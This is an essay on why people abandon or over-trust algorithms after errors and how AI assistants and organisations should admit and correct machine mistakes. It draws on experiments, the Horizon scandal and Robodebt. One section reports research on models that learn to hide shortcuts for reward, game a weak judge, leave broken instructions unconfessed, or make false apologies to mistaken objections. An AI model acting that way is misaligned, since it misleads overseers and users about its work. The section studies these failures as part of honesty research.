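People who had seen the model's forecasts were much less likely to choose it, although it was better than the participants at both tasks. In forecasts about the students, the model was off by an average of 22 percentiles and the participants by 27. The model's forecasts would have earned participants an average of $1.78, compared with $1.38 for their own. On the airline task, the model's error was about half the participants', and a single forecast would have earned them 49 cents if they used the model's and 30 cents if they used their own. Across all five experiments, 83% of the people who saw both sets of forecasts saw the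 model do better, but they were still among the least likely to choose it.

In one experiment, people turned away from a model after seeing it perform, even though the alternative was a stranger's forecasts rather than their own. Pride in their own judgement therefore can't fully explain why they did so.

The student model was also poor in absolute terms. If students' percentiles are evenly spread, guessing 50 every time would be off by about 25 on average, which is hardly worse than the model. People who lost confidence in it were therefore right that it was inaccurate, but they then chose an even worse forecaster. The airline model had a much larger advantage, and seeing it perform reduced the share of people who chose it by about 14 percentage points, compared with 40 for the student model. The tasks and participants also differed, so the size of the advantage may not be the only reason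 for the difference.

### Why one error counts for so much

One proposed reason people abandon a model after seeing it fail is that they expect machines to be nearly perfect. Participants who had seen no airline forecasts expected the model to rank 30 of the 50 states exactly right, and it got six. But they expected to get 17 right themselves, and people got about two. Their expectations of themselves were even less realistic, yet seeing their own results did not put them off using their own forecasts. In every group, people also thought the model was more likely than they were to make a perfect forecast. High expectations may make the disappointment worse, but they don't explain why people forgive their own errors and not the machine's.

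Another reason people abandon a useful system after seeing it fail is that they believe machines can't learn from mistakes. Reich, Kaju and Maglio (2022), in *How to overcome algorithm aversion*, told 200 people about either a psychologist or an algorithm whose personality assessments were right 80% of the time. On a seven-point scale, people rated the psychologist's ability to learn from mistakes at 5.8 and the algorithm's at 4.5. They also trusted the psychologist slightly more, although both had the same accuracy. The belief is sometimes correct. When a caseworker overturns an automated benefits system's refusal, the system will repeat the mistake unless someone collects the corrections and uses them to change it.

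People may also take one odd mistake as a sign of general incompetence. In *People Avoid Algorithms (and Other People) After Seeing Them Make Blatant Mistakes*, Müller-Trede, Sajons and Shvartsman studied blatant mistakes, which even someone with little expertise can confidently recognise. Participants avoided both a predictive model and a language model more after such mistakes than after equally large errors that were harder to spot. They similarly avoided a person who had made a blatant mistake. Some of what looks like prejudice against machines may therefore be a reaction to the kind of mistake.

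At the benefits office, a refusal that gives the claimant's birth date as 2091 could damage trust more than a misread payslip, even if payslip errors harm far more people. Catching impossible dates automatically would help keep the system in use. But if the office removes only the obvious errors, the system will seem to caseworkers never to fail, and they may stop looking for the errors that are hard to notice.

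*Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (Anthis, Cha and colleagues, 2026) found no clear sign that failures on easy tasks put people off an AI tool more than failures on hard ones. The 577 participants saw the tool's attempts at ten diagrams, of which one, three or five failed. They then bid for the chance to use the tool themselves, with a reward of 50 cents if it drew the right diagram. Average bids were 23 cents when the failures were on simple diagrams and 25 cents when they were on complex ones, a difference that could be due to chance. Participants learned whether each attempt had succeeded, so failures on complex diagrams were no harder to notice, which may be why this result differs from the one on blatant mistakes.

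Bids averaged 27 cents after people saw the tool fail once, 24 after three failures and 21 after five. Someone who expected the tool to keep succeeding at the rate they had seen should have bid 45, 35 and 25 cents. People undervalued the tool most when it had worked best. The average bid was only 6 cents lower after five failures than after one, though the observed success rates justified a drop of 20. People may have bid low partly because they doubted they could write a good prompt. Everyone saw at least one failure, so the experiment can't show how much the first one lowered bids.

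### How general the double standard is

*AI aversion or appreciation?* (2025) combined 442 results from 163 studies with 82,078 participants. People preferred AI to a person, by 0.27 standard deviations, when they thought it was more capable and didn't think the decision needed to take individual circumstances into account. Otherwise they preferred a person, by 0.50 standard deviations. Claimants with complicated lives may well think their circumstances matter, so a benefits office is likely to meet aversion to AI even before the system makes an error. The review covers preferences in general, so it is a poor guide to how much one error changes them.

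Experts may be harder to persuade to rely on an algorithm. Collins's *Algorithm aversion* quotes research by Logg, Minson and Moore in which people often gave more weight to advice from an algorithm than from a person. This preference weakened when they had to choose between the algorithm's estimate and their own. Professional forecasters relied on the algorithm less than lay people did and were less accurate as a result.

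#### Which method is normal

In most of these experiments the machine was the newcomer. Tariq, Fugelsang and Koehler (2025), in *Using conventional framing to offset bias against algorithmic errors*, varied this in two fictional cases with 1,199 participants. In one, a college tested a method of picking out applicants who would fail to graduate, and it missed 16 of 30. In the other, a factory's test for faulty loudspeakers missed 12 of 30. Some participants read that people normally did the job, and others that an algorithm did. The normal method had been in use for ten years, 85% of the field used it, and the organisation depended on it. The table gives the share who still recommended the method that had made the errors:

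| Normal method | Method that erred | College | Factory |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | People | 55% | 48% |
| People | Algorithm | 11% | 6% |
| Algorithm | People | 18% | 7% |
| Algorithm | Algorithm | 19% | 31% |

When the algorithm was the normal method, the preference for people disappeared in one case and reversed in the other. Participants still judged the algorithm's errors more severely, but in the college case the difference fell from 0.78 to 0.31 points on a six-point scale. Some of this preference for the normal method is reasonable, because ten years of widespread use is evidence that a method works and replacing it would be disruptive. If the result carries over to real workplaces, an error in the benefits system's first month could lead staff to abandon it, while the same error five years later might hardly affect how they use it.

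#### The same wrong grade with two labels

People can have a lower opinion of a machine than of a person and still correct the machine's errors less. Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026), in *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, asked 1,339 Greek teachers to review a piece of student work with a grade of 5 out of 10. The grade was always wrong, as some teachers saw work that deserved 8 and others saw work that deserved 2. A list beside the grade marked each of the student's five answers as correct or incorrect. The researchers randomly labelled the grade as coming from a colleague or from an AI system.

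When the grade was too harsh, teachers who thought a colleague had given it ended up an average of 1.4 points from the correct mark. The AI label increased this gap by 0.3 points (22%) after statistical adjustment, with a plausible range of 0.1 to 0.5 points. When the grade was too generous, the label made no clear difference, but the estimate was too imprecise to rule out a moderate effect in either direction.

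The teachers nevertheless rated the AI as less able than the colleague, whether the grade was harsh or generous. Goulas and colleagues attribute much of the effect on harsh grades to how able and responsible teachers thought the AI was. That explanation is hard to reconcile with the lower ratings. The teachers also gave the ratings only after grading, so their grades may have influenced their ratings. The evidence for the effect of the label itself is stronger because the labels were randomly assigned.

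A wrongful refusal resembles an unduly harsh grade, so caseworkers might complain about the system and still let its wrongful refusals stand more often than they would a colleague's. The teachers each reviewed one grade and never had to decide whether to keep using the AI, which is the decision that algorithm aversion affects. Staff in the same office can both avoid the system and leave its errors uncorrected when they do use it, so the office should measure how often they use it separately from how often they correct it.

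### Comparing the remedies

*Interaction Context is Key* (Capogrosso, Treffers and Welpe, 2025) combined 89 results from 32 experiments on reducing algorithm aversion. The average improvement was a modest 0.23 standard deviations. Changing the setting in which people used the algorithm worked best, at 0.55. One such change is telling people how many others found the algorithm useful, but this could increase the use of a bad system as easily as a good one.

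The remedies below raised or lowered the share of people who chose the algorithm. The rows come from different tasks, so only the two figures within a row are comparable.

| Remedy | Share without it | Share with it | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Show the model's and the person's results case by case | 65% | 23% | Dietvorst and colleagues, 2015 |
| State that the algorithm is right 80% of the time | 27% | 51% | Reich and colleagues |
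| Show its record rising to 80%, instead of just stating 80% | 51% | 66% | Reich and colleagues |
| Call it a "machine learning algorithm" | 44% | 67% | Reich and colleagues |

#### Letting people adjust the output

In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2016) offered people a model that forecast students' results on a maths test. Only 32% chose it when they had to accept its forecasts unchanged, compared with 76% when they could adjust each one by up to 10 percentiles. In a later online experiment, 47% chose the model when they couldn't change its forecasts, 71% when they could adjust them by up to 10 percentiles, and 68% when they could adjust them by up to two. The model was off by 17.5 percentiles on average, so a change of two could rarely correct a bad forecast. People seem to have wanted some control, even if it was too little to fix the errors.

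Small adjustments also preserved the model's accuracy. In an airline experiment, people who could change ten of the 20 forecasts by any amount chose the model 77% of the time. But they were no more accurate than people who couldn't change any, partly because they made large changes.

The benefits office can't copy this directly, because a caseworker can't adjust a refusal by two points. She can only uphold or overturn it. The closest equivalent might be to let her correct a fact, such as the monthly income, and have the system recalculate the decision. She would gain some control, and every change would depend on a document in the file. None of the experiments described here tested that arrangement.

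#### Stating the error rates

Everyone in the maths-test experiment knew the model's average error before choosing, and two-thirds still rejected the unchangeable version. Stating an error rate is not enough by itself. It did help in Reich's experiment, but people there were choosing between an algorithm and a psychologist whose record they didn't know. They may have chosen the algorithm only because they knew its record.

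The office also has to give caseworkers the error rate for the kind of decision they are checking. A caseworker who hears that the system is 98% accurate overall and then finds six errors in 50 refusals may conclude that it is broken. The office should tell her that about one in nine refusals is wrong, which also gives her a reason to keep checking.

The 2015 experiments give little evidence that people will keep using a system if they are shown that the alternative is worse. Participants saw their own forecasts beside the model's, and most still chose their own. However, they saw the results one student at a time, which made each of the model's errors vivid and left them to work out the overall record for themselves. A plain comparison, such as "50 errors in 1,000 claims by hand, 20 with the system", might work better. An office could test this by recording how caseworkers use the system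 before and after they see the figures.

#### Showing that the system learns

In Reich's experiments, evidence of improvement raised trust in an algorithm from 4.5 to 5.0 out of 7, the same as trust in a psychologist. People saw a record in which the algorithm was right 60% of the time in its first three months, 70% in its first six and 80% in its first year. If those figures are cumulative and the workload was steady, it was right 90% of the time in the last six months. People may therefore have trusted the algorithm more simply because it appeared to be more than 80% accurate by then.

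The effect of the name is more worrying, because the words "machine learning" made people more willing to use an algorithm even though the label gave no information about its accuracy. If the office's system doesn't learn from corrections, calling it "machine learning" would mislead staff. Once tests show that a specific repair works, the office could instead report that repair, with the error rates before and after.

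### When rejection is justified

Whether to stop using a system depends on how it compares with the alternative. Caseworkers make two and a half times as many errors by hand as the system does. Working by hand would still do less harm if the system's errors were on average more than two and a half times as harmful as the caseworkers'. Working by hand would also be better if the system's error rate had risen above 5%.

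A caseworker can work out how far her own experience supports that second possibility. If she checks *n* randomly chosen decisions and finds *k* errors, the evidence for an error rate of 5% over one of 2% is

(0.05/0.02)^*k* × (0.95/0.98)^(*n* − *k*)

A result above 1 favours an error rate of 5%, and a result below 1 favours 2%. Each error multiplies the result by 2.5, and about 30 correct decisions cancel it out. One error in 50 decisions gives 0.54, which slightly favours the lower rate. Three errors in 50 give 3.6, which is a good reason to ask for an audit but not to abandon the system. A caseworker who remembers the error and forgets the 30 correct decisions will overreact. So will one who hears about decisions only when claimants win their appeals, because those decisions are not a random sample.

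The formula treats errors as independent, but a machine's errors often aren't. Software that misreads a payslip because of its layout will probably misread every payslip with the same layout, whereas a tired colleague who misreads one may read the next correctly. A caseworker can therefore learn more about similar cases from one machine error than from one human error, so some of the double standard is reasonable.

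An error that affects one identifiable kind of case justifies rejecting the system for those cases only. Suppose 200 claims a month come from an employer whose payslips show the total for the year first, and the system gets half of these claims wrong. Caseworkers should decide these claims by hand until someone fixes the fault, even if they get 5% wrong themselves. The error gives them no similar reason to reject the system's work on other payslips.

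### Telling a learned weakness from an overreaction

A rise in overrides doesn't show whether a caseworker has learned anything. Suppose two caseworkers have each signed a bad refusal based on one of these payslips. Over the following weeks, each reviews 40 decisions involving such payslips, 20 of them wrong, and 400 other decisions, eight of them wrong.

| Overturned | First caseworker | Second caseworker |
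|---|---|---|
| Wrong decisions with these payslips | 18 of 20 | 19 of 20 |
| Correct decisions with these payslips | 1 of 20 | 10 of 20 |
| Wrong decisions on other claims | 3 of 8 | 5 of 8 |
| Correct decisions on other claims | 2 of 392 | 60 of 392 |

The first caseworker has learned where the system fails. The second catches three more errors, so she would look like the better reviewer by catch rate alone, but she also overrides 67 more correct decisions. To tell the two apart, the office has to audit a sample of overrides and calculate the false rejection rate separately for claims that resemble the original error and claims that don't.

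The office can also ask a caseworker which decisions she distrusts and then test her answer on claims she hasn't seen. If she says the system misreads payslips from one employer, experienced staff can check 30 of them in about five hours. If they find 15 errors, she has found a fault that the office should report to the supplier. If they find none, the true error rate for those payslips could still be as high as about 11%, so the check rules out the serious fault she suspected but not a smaller one. If she distrusts "everything", the office has nothing specific to test and should show her the results of its ordinary audits.

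Some caseworkers stop using a system without having seen it fail. In *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*, Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026) had people make a series of personal finance decisions with advice from an AI. The advice was always sound, and participants never learned whether they or the AI had been right. Even so, those who considered themselves experts accepted less of the advice as the session went on. Wolczynski and colleagues attribute this to the effort of repeatedly reconciling the advice with their own judgement.

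The decline was smaller when the AI gave advice on only some decisions and explained that it was being selective. The researchers chose at random which decisions got no advice, so better advice can't explain the difference. However, people who did not consider themselves experts tended to accept less advice from the selective AI, so fewer recommendations may not suit new staff.

Timing can help show whether a caseworker is using the system less because she is tired or because she saw it make an error. If her use drops the day after a wrong refusal, the error is the more likely cause. If it declines gradually over months, or falls every afternoon and recovers every morning, the office should look at her workload first. Reassuring her that the system is accurate would do little good if she already believes that and is tired of disputing its decisions.

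## What a machine should say after it has made an error

An AI assistant's message about its own error affects whether people repair the damage and how they use the assistant afterwards. Suppose the benefits office's assistant copies figures from claimants' documents into their files. It has entered 1,900 as one claimant's monthly income, but that is the payslip's total for the year so far. The monthly figure is 950, and the office has refused the claim because of the mistake.

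### The parts of an admission

The message should describe the error precisely enough for the caseworker to see it for herself. She also needs to know what the wrong figure affected, because correcting the file doesn't withdraw the refusal letter. The message should separate what the assistant has corrected from what it has left for her, or she may assume that everything is done. It should also include what is still unknown, such as whether the assistant misread other payslips with the same layout, and what she should check.

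*Who's Sorry Now* (Ashktorab, Buccella and colleagues, 2025) summarises the philosopher Nick Smith's twelve features of an ideal apology. A machine can supply some of them, such as setting out the facts, naming the harm and addressing the person who suffered it. Others are harder, because a machine can't be sincerely sorry if it has no feelings, and it can commit itself to reform only if someone changes the software. Ashktorab and colleagues note that an apology can lack some of the twelve features and still count as one. A machine can supply most of the parts a caseworker needs, so it makes sense to put those before expressions of regret.

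### Apologies, explanations, promises and denials

Most experiments on what a machine should say after an error have used robots. *Robots who goof*, from the University of Michigan, describes one by Connor Esterwood and Lionel Robert in which 164 people worked with a robot in a virtual warehouse. The robot loaded boxes onto a conveyor belt by serial number, and the person checked its work. When it picked a wrong box, it apologised, explained that it had seen the wrong serial number, promised to do better, or denied the mistake ("I picked the correct box so something else must have gone wrong").

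*When Robots Say No* (2025) cites a review that found mixed results for these four responses. *Oops, I Did It Again (But I Know It)* (2026) cites research in which detailed explanations restored trust better than generic acknowledgements, and other research in which explanations worked better still when the robot also apologised. *WSM-Aware HRI* (2026), a paper on how robots should recover from failures, cites experiments in which denying a mistake was sometimes worse than not responding.

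Ashktorab and colleagues ran a similar comparison with a chatbot. Their 162 online participants read conversations in which the chatbot made one of three mistakes: it suggested careers based on gender stereotypes, invented a citation or got the time of a reservation wrong. The user, Alice, pointed out the mistake, and participants chose between two apologies, each followed by the same successful correction. The apologies were rote (little more than "I'm sorry"), explanatory (describing how the mistake had come about) or empathic (focusing on the harm to Alice).

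Participants generally preferred explanations, but they favoured empathy when the error was a stereotype and had no clear preference when it was an invented citation. The experiment measured which message people liked, not whether they used the chatbot more sensibly afterwards. Alice also found every mistake herself, so the results are weak evidence of how people react when a chatbot reports an error they had not noticed.

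Researchers disagree about whether the machine should blame itself. *When Robots Say No* cites a navigation experiment by Bai and Chen in which blaming outside factors repaired trust best. Ashktorab and colleagues cite a study with the opposite result, in which robots that admitted an internal fault kept more trust than robots that shifted the blame. They also cite Kim and Song, whose results may reconcile the two findings. Humanlike agents did better when they blamed themselves, while machinelike agents did better when they blamed their surroundings.

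The office shouldn't choose an explanation by how much trust it restores. "The scan was blurred" and "I read the wrong line" lead the caseworker to check different things. If the payslip was legible, the first explanation would send her looking for blurred scans while the assistant kept misreading clear ones.

### Failures of competence and failures of honesty

People respond differently to mistakes than to bad faith. *Timing is Key for Robot Trust Repair* (Robinette, Howard and Wagner, 2016) reviews experiments in which people judged each other. In a game played for money, players forgave a partner's honest mistake if the partner promised to do better, but they did not forgive deliberate deception. In another experiment, people judged job candidates who had done something wrong in an earlier job. Admitting ignorance, such as not knowing about a law, helped somewhat when the fault was incompetence,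 but blaming pressure from a boss worked better when the fault was a lack of integrity.

Sebo, Krishnamurthi and Scassellati (2019), in *I Don't Believe You*, had a robot break a promise during a competitive game. They varied whether the breach looked like incompetence or bad faith and whether the robot apologised for it or denied it. According to *When Robots Say No*, an apology could help when people put the failure down to incompetence. Sebo and colleagues had 82 participants, about 20 for each combination, which is too few to estimate precisely how much an apology helps.

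If an assistant says it checked a payslip it never opened, the error is closer to dishonesty than to incompetence, whatever the cause, unlike simply misreading the payslip. An apology is a poor remedy for this because it comes from the same source as the false report. The caseworker needs evidence that doesn't depend on the assistant's account, such as a log of the files it opened.

### Promises and repeated errors

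Promises help least when the machine fails again. *Oops, I Did It Again (But I Know It)* cites an experiment in which a robot that promised to improve and then failed lost more trust than a robot that had not responded to its first failure. If the benefits assistant promised never to make another error, a caseworker who reads 50 entries a day would probably see it break that promise the same day.

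A machine that truthfully reports a fix gives people a reason to expect fewer mistakes of that kind. In a long explanation used in *Modeling Trust Dynamics in Robot-Assisted Delivery* (2025), a robot blamed a smudged camera and added that a staff member had cleaned the lens. The same study used "I'll make sure it doesn't happen again" as part of an apology, but that promise gives people no such reason because it doesn't describe a fix.

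Esterwood and Robert also tested the four responses over several errors. *When Robots Say No* reports that none restored trust to its earlier level, though the robot kept making mistakes, which may not have left enough time for trust to recover. *WSM-Aware HRI* similarly reports that apologies, explanations and promises become less effective as errors accumulate. This seems like good judgement on people's part, because each new error is evidence about the machine and repeating an apology adds nothing to that evidence.

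### When to send the message

Robinette and colleagues found that the same words worked much better at some moments than at others. In their online experiment, a robot guided people through a simulated office to a meeting room. For most of them, it made the error of taking a roundabout route. A fire alarm then sounded, and people had 30 seconds to get out. They could follow the robot to an unmarked exit or take a marked one at about the same distance.

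*When Should a Robot Apologize* (Nayyar and Wagner, 2018) reports how many people followed a robot in an emergency after it had led them to a meeting room. If the robot had taken a direct route, 71% followed it, compared with 24% if it had taken a roundabout route and given no message. Other robots apologised or promised to do better, either on reaching the meeting room or during the emergency. In the combined results, 40% of people followed the robot when the message came at the meeting room and 79% when it came during the emergency.

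The experiment had 319 participants in eight groups, and 126 of the participants received either an early or a late message. The 39-point difference therefore has a margin of error of about 16 points either way. Robinette and colleagues concluded that the early messages had failed, but the gap between 24% and 40% is too uncertain to rule out a useful benefit.

Attention may partly explain why the late messages worked. The researchers excluded the 29% of participants who could not identify the robot's message afterwards. Those who remembered a message from the emergency had presumably been looking at the robot while choosing an exit, and may have been more likely to follow it regardless of the message. An empty speech bubble did not significantly increase the number of followers, so the words probably mattered too. In the follow-up experiment, reported in *When Should a Robot Apologize*, late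 messages again worked better, and attention seemed to strongly influence whether people followed the robot.

Robinette and colleagues advise a robot to wait until the next decision that calls for trust before addressing its mistake. This would be bad advice for the benefits office, where a family may be without money until someone reverses the refusal. The assistant should report the error at once, then repeat the relevant part when the caseworker next opens a payslip with the same layout and can use the reminder.

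### More trust in the same machine

The robot in the evacuation experiment was no better at finding exits after it apologised, but people who got a late apology or promise followed the robot about as often as people whose robot had made no mistake. In another group, the robot said during the emergency that its exit was closer. This also persuaded people to follow it again, although the two exits were about equally far away and participants did not try to confirm the claim.

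An apology can therefore restore trust without making the machine any more reliable. If people have stopped using a good system after one visible error, an apology that brings them back would reduce errors overall. But the same apology would work equally well for a system they were right to abandon, so it can't help them judge which kind they have.

The office should therefore judge a message by whether it leads to appropriate reliance. Suppose the office tries three responses to an error, then gives each group of caseworkers 1,000 later entries to review, 20 of them wrong. The results might look like this:

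| Response to the error | Trust rating, out of 7 | Wrong entries accepted, out of 20 | Correct entries redone by hand, out of 980 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No message | 3.5 | 8 | 200 |
| Apology only | 5.0 | 14 | 50 |
| Specific admission | 4.5 | 5 | 60 |

These invented figures show how an office could choose the wrong message by relying on a trust survey. The apology has the highest rating and saves a great deal of needless work, but caseworkers who see it accept six more wrong entries than they would with no message. The specific admission leads to ten more needless repeats than the apology but stops nine more errors. In a real trial, the office would assign the messages at random. It would also plant errors, because 20 wrong entries are too few for a reliable comparison.

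A good message has little effect beyond making people more careful with payslips that show a yearly total, so the office should count entries from those payslips separately.

### Errors that an assistant fails to report

All of this assumes that the assistant reports its errors. Developers usually train language models to increase a score, called a reward. If a polished answer that hides a shortcut scores better than an honest one, training can encourage the model to hide shortcuts.

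OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes an attempt to train models to admit their faults. After answering, the model receives a further instruction to write a "confession", in which it lists the instructions that the answer should have followed, assesses whether the answer followed each one and notes any uncertainties or difficult judgements. During training, another model scores the confession for honesty alone. That score never affects the reward for the answer, so the model is not penalised for admitting a fault.

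In one of OpenAI's examples, a model had to write a letter from a chef in sentences that alternated between 12 and 18 words. It put a word count after each sentence, but the counts were wrong. In its confession, the model reported that it had not met the requirement.

OpenAI trained a version of GPT-5 Thinking in this way and tested it on tasks designed to provoke misbehaviour. On average, the model broke an instruction and then failed to confess in 4.4% of cases. If that is a share of all answers, as OpenAI's definition suggests, the model left more than 4.4% of its failures unreported. For example, if it broke instructions in 20% of its answers, it would have left 22% of those failures unreported.

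In another experiment, OpenAI deliberately used a weak judge that the model could fool. The model's answers got worse while the judge scored them higher. The same judge scored the model's confessions, yet these became more accurate, and by the end the model admitted nearly every failure.

In January 2026 Boaz Barak and three colleagues at OpenAI explained why they expected confessions to work. They compared a confession to an "anonymous tip line" through which the model turns itself in and still keeps the reward for its original answer (quoted in Willison, 2026). They also argued that a judge can verify one admitted fault more easily than search an answer for every possible fault, so true confessions should be easy to reward.

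The argument is weaker for confessions that report no fault. One objection in the LessWrong discussion *Being honest in confessions is the path of least resistance* is that checking a model's report that "this is fine" is as hard as checking the original work. If later models get better at predicting which false reassurances will pass, training may stop favouring honesty. OpenAI describes its results as an early proof of concept from small experiments.

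For the benefits office, the larger problem is that a model can report only the faults it can detect. According to OpenAI, almost all the missed confessions came from genuine confusion, such as unclear instructions or a mistake the model had not recognised. The misread payslip is an unrecognised mistake, so if someone asked the assistant straight away whether it had entered the right income, it would probably confirm 1,900. It is more likely to find the error when new evidence arrives, such as the next month's payslip.

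The office therefore has good reason to open a file when the model reports a fault in it, but can't rely on a report of no fault to rule a file out. The office would also need to know how often the model reports faults in correct work. If the model did so for 2% of the 9,800 correct decisions a month, the office would have 196 false alarms to check alongside at most 200 real errors.

### Apologising for a correct answer

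An assistant can also admit errors it has not made. For example, if a caseworker writes "That income looks wrong", the assistant may apologise and change a correct figure. OpenAI says its research showed that models can become too agreeable when training gives too much weight to what users prefer. Ashktorab's participants had no chance to notice this problem because they saw only justified objections.

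Suppose the assistant makes 10,000 entries a month, 200 of them wrong. Caseworkers question half of the wrong entries and 1% of the correct ones, which makes 100 justified objections and 98 mistaken ones. If the assistant accepts every objection, it corrects 100 entries and introduces 98 new errors. If it checks the payslip again each time and reaches the right answer in 90% of cases, it corrects 90 entries and introduces about 10 new errors.

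The office can test for false apologies by raising the same objection, without any new evidence, to 50 correct entries and 50 wrong ones. If the assistant backs down on 45 of the wrong entries and 40 of the correct ones, its apologies carry almost no information. For the objections in the example, an apology would raise the chance that the entry was wrong only from 51% to 53%. The office should repeat the test with a document that supports the objection, because an assistant that never backs down is no better.

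When a caseworker objects to a figure, the assistant should recheck the evidence before it apologises. If the figure was right, a useful reply is "The payslip shows 950 for the month, on the fourth line. Do you have a later one?" She may have a document the assistant hasn't seen, and this reply gives her a reason to produce it.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI ask of their models

*Claude's Constitution* describes the character and values Anthropic wants its Claude models to have. Askell and Carlsmith write there that Claude should take ownership of its mistakes, care about their consequences and try to learn from them, as an ethically mature adult would, but without "excessive anxiety, self-flagellation, perfectionism, or scrupulosity". They argue that people who are anxious about failing often behave worse because fear distorts their judgement, and that a more settled model should find it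 easier to express uncertainty or to push back when something seems wrong.

This guidance is a reason to avoid both grovelling and false apologies. Learning from a mistake is harder to arrange. Askell and Carlsmith mention that Claude may lose its memory at the end of a conversation, so an assistant may not remember an error when it handles the next claim unless the office keeps a record and gives it to the assistant.

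OpenAI's equivalent is the Model Spec, its public description of how its models should behave. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* announced a revision in October 2026 that organises the guidance around five values. In Newsroom America's summary, *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), honesty includes being truthful about what the model has done and what it is uncertain about, and care includes doing work that people can rely on. The revision also expands the guidance on controlling and communicating side effects. In the office's case, that would mean correcting the wrong income and also reporting that it had led to a refusal.

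Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, finds that the Spec relies on rules of action, while Anthropic emphasises character. Under the revised Spec, the model should support people's attempts to correct it, make its actions easy to follow and flag evidence that it is misaligned. The earlier list of risks separated mistaken goals from errors in carrying out a task, and Mowshowitz criticises the new list for putting both under failures that originate with the model. The distinction matters when a machine admits an error, because a caseworker would want to know which had occurred, just as she would want to distinguish a misreading from a false report.

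OpenAI has also addressed agreeableness more directly. An August 2026 update to the Spec clarified how models should handle false or unsupported premises, according to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026). A mistaken objection usually contains such a premise. In October, OpenAI made the free version of GPT-6 less flattering, according to Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes* (2026). This may not reduce false apologies, since a model can give in to a mistaken objection without flattering the user.

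The constitution is more useful for setting the tone of an admission, and the Spec is more useful for deciding what the admission should include, so an office could use both when it writes instructions for its assistant. Neither document is evidence of how the models behave. Anthropic warns that Claude may not always live up to its constitution, and OpenAI says that its models do not yet fully reflect the Spec.

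### Three messages about one wrong figure

The assistant entered the wrong income on 3 March, and the office refused the claim on 5 March. On 2 April the claimant sends another payslip, which shows 950 for the month and 2,850 for the year so far. The assistant compares it with the file and finds the mistake. A poor message would be:

> There was a discrepancy in the income information for this claim. The record has now been updated.

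Both sentences are true, but the caseworker can't tell from them which figure was wrong or who entered it, and "updated" suggests the matter is closed. They give her no reason to review the refusal, which still stands.

An over-apologetic message might be:

> I am so sorry. I made a terrible mistake with this claimant's income, and I understand if you no longer trust me. I take full responsibility and promise it will never happen again.

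In this message the assistant accepts blame, but it gives less information than in the poor one, because it doesn't say whether it has corrected the file. The caseworker would have to ask what happened. The assistant also can't keep its promise.

A good message would be:

> On 3 March I entered this claimant's monthly income as 1,900, the payslip's total for the year so far, instead of 950. The office refused the claim on 5 March because of my error, and at 950 the claimant appears to qualify. I'm sorry. I have corrected the income and kept the old figure in the file's history, but I have not changed the decision or contacted the claimant. Could you check the income against the payslip (link to the line) and review the refusal today? Fourteen other claims, listed below, have payslips with this layout, and I don't know whether I misread those too.

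The two-word apology is enough to acknowledge the harm without obscuring the facts. The link matters because the assistant has already misread this payslip, and its correction could also be wrong. The list shows the caseworker which files to distrust. At ten minutes each, she can check all 14 in under two and a half hours, and she has no new reason to redo the rest of the assistant's work.

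## How an organisation should admit, correct and learn from machine errors

When an assistant reports a misread payslip, a caseworker can correct that file, but only the office can look for other people with the same problem, pay them what it owes and get the fault repaired. The best-documented failure to do this is the British Post Office's, which lasted about twenty years.

### The Post Office and Horizon

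In 1999 the Post Office began installing Horizon, an accounting system supplied by Fujitsu, in its branches. Self-employed postmasters ran most of these branches. Horizon calculated how much cash and stock each branch should hold, and if a branch held less, the Post Office generally made the postmaster pay the difference.

Some of these shortfalls existed only in the software. In 2015 a postmaster in Dalmellington, Scotland, recorded the arrival of £8,000 in cash. The screen didn't clear, so the postmaster pressed Enter again, and Horizon recorded the same £8,000 four times. The branch appeared to be £24,000 short. Fujitsu then found more than 100 similar cases going back to 2010, according to the High Court judgment of December 2019 that exposed Horizon's faults.

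Some Fujitsu employees knew before the rollout of the Post Office's Horizon system that it could produce false losses and gains, and postmasters complained about its figures, according to *No ordinary scandal* (2025). In 2010 staff from the Post Office and Fujitsu discussed a fault that affected about 60 branches. They warned in their notes that branches could lose confidence in Horizon if the fault became widely known, and that it might affect court cases. In 2013 a barrister advised the Post Office that a Fujitsu engineer, its main expert witness, had failed to tell the courts about faults he knew of.

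The Post Office dismissed each complaint separately. If nobody could find the cause of a shortfall, it assumed that the postmaster had been careless or had stolen the money. Many postmasters later testified that the helpline had told them nobody else was having trouble. The Post Office also insisted, wrongly, that Fujitsu couldn't alter a branch's accounts remotely, which seemed to leave the postmaster as the only suspect.

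English law made it harder for postmasters to defend themselves. Until 2000, a prosecutor who relied on a computer record had to show that the computer had been working properly. Parliament repealed that rule, which had been a nuisance in the many cases where nobody seriously doubted the computer. Courts went back to presuming that a computer had worked properly unless there was evidence that it hadn't. But the evidence postmasters needed was in Fujitsu's fault records, which they couldn't see and the prosecution often failed to disclose.

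Under the presumption, courts also treat a system's general reliability as evidence about a disputed figure, which can be a serious mistake. Suppose 10,000 branches balance their accounts each month. The software creates a false shortfall at 10 of them, and postmasters steal from another 10. The software is right 99.9% of the time, yet it causes half of the 20 shortfalls. In January 2025 the Ministry of Justice asked for views on changing the presumption.

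In July 2025, Sir Wyn Williams, the retired judge who chairs the public inquiry into Horizon, published the first volume of his final report, which covers the harm to postmasters and their compensation. He found that the Post Office had "maintained the fiction" that Horizon's data was always accurate, though its managers should have known otherwise. Courts wrongly convicted about 1,000 people between 1999 and 2015, and there was a "real possibility" that 13 people killed themselves because of their experiences, according to The Independent's *Post Office Horizon scandal may have caused at least 13 suicides*. The Post Office's chair, Nigel Railton, admitted that it "did not listen to postmasters" (Post Office, 2025).

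Volume 1 doesn't settle who was responsible. The rest of the report could not appear before September 2026, according to Post Office Scandal's *Post Office Inquiry final report delayed yet again*, and police were waiting for it before recommending charges. By 1 December 2026 police were focusing on 15 suspects, according to headlines collected in NewsNow's *Horizon Scandal News*.

### Robodebt

Horizon's figures were wrong because the software had faults. In Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2015 to 2019, the software worked as its designers intended, but the method was unlawful. The software spread a person's yearly income from tax records evenly over 26 fortnights and compared the result with the income the person had reported while claiming benefits.

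Suppose someone earned 2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then lost the job and correctly reported no income for the other half. The yearly total is 26,000, so averaging gives 1,000 for every fortnight. The person appears to have hidden 1,000 in each of 13 fortnights. The arithmetic is correct, but the average doesn't show what the person earned while claiming.

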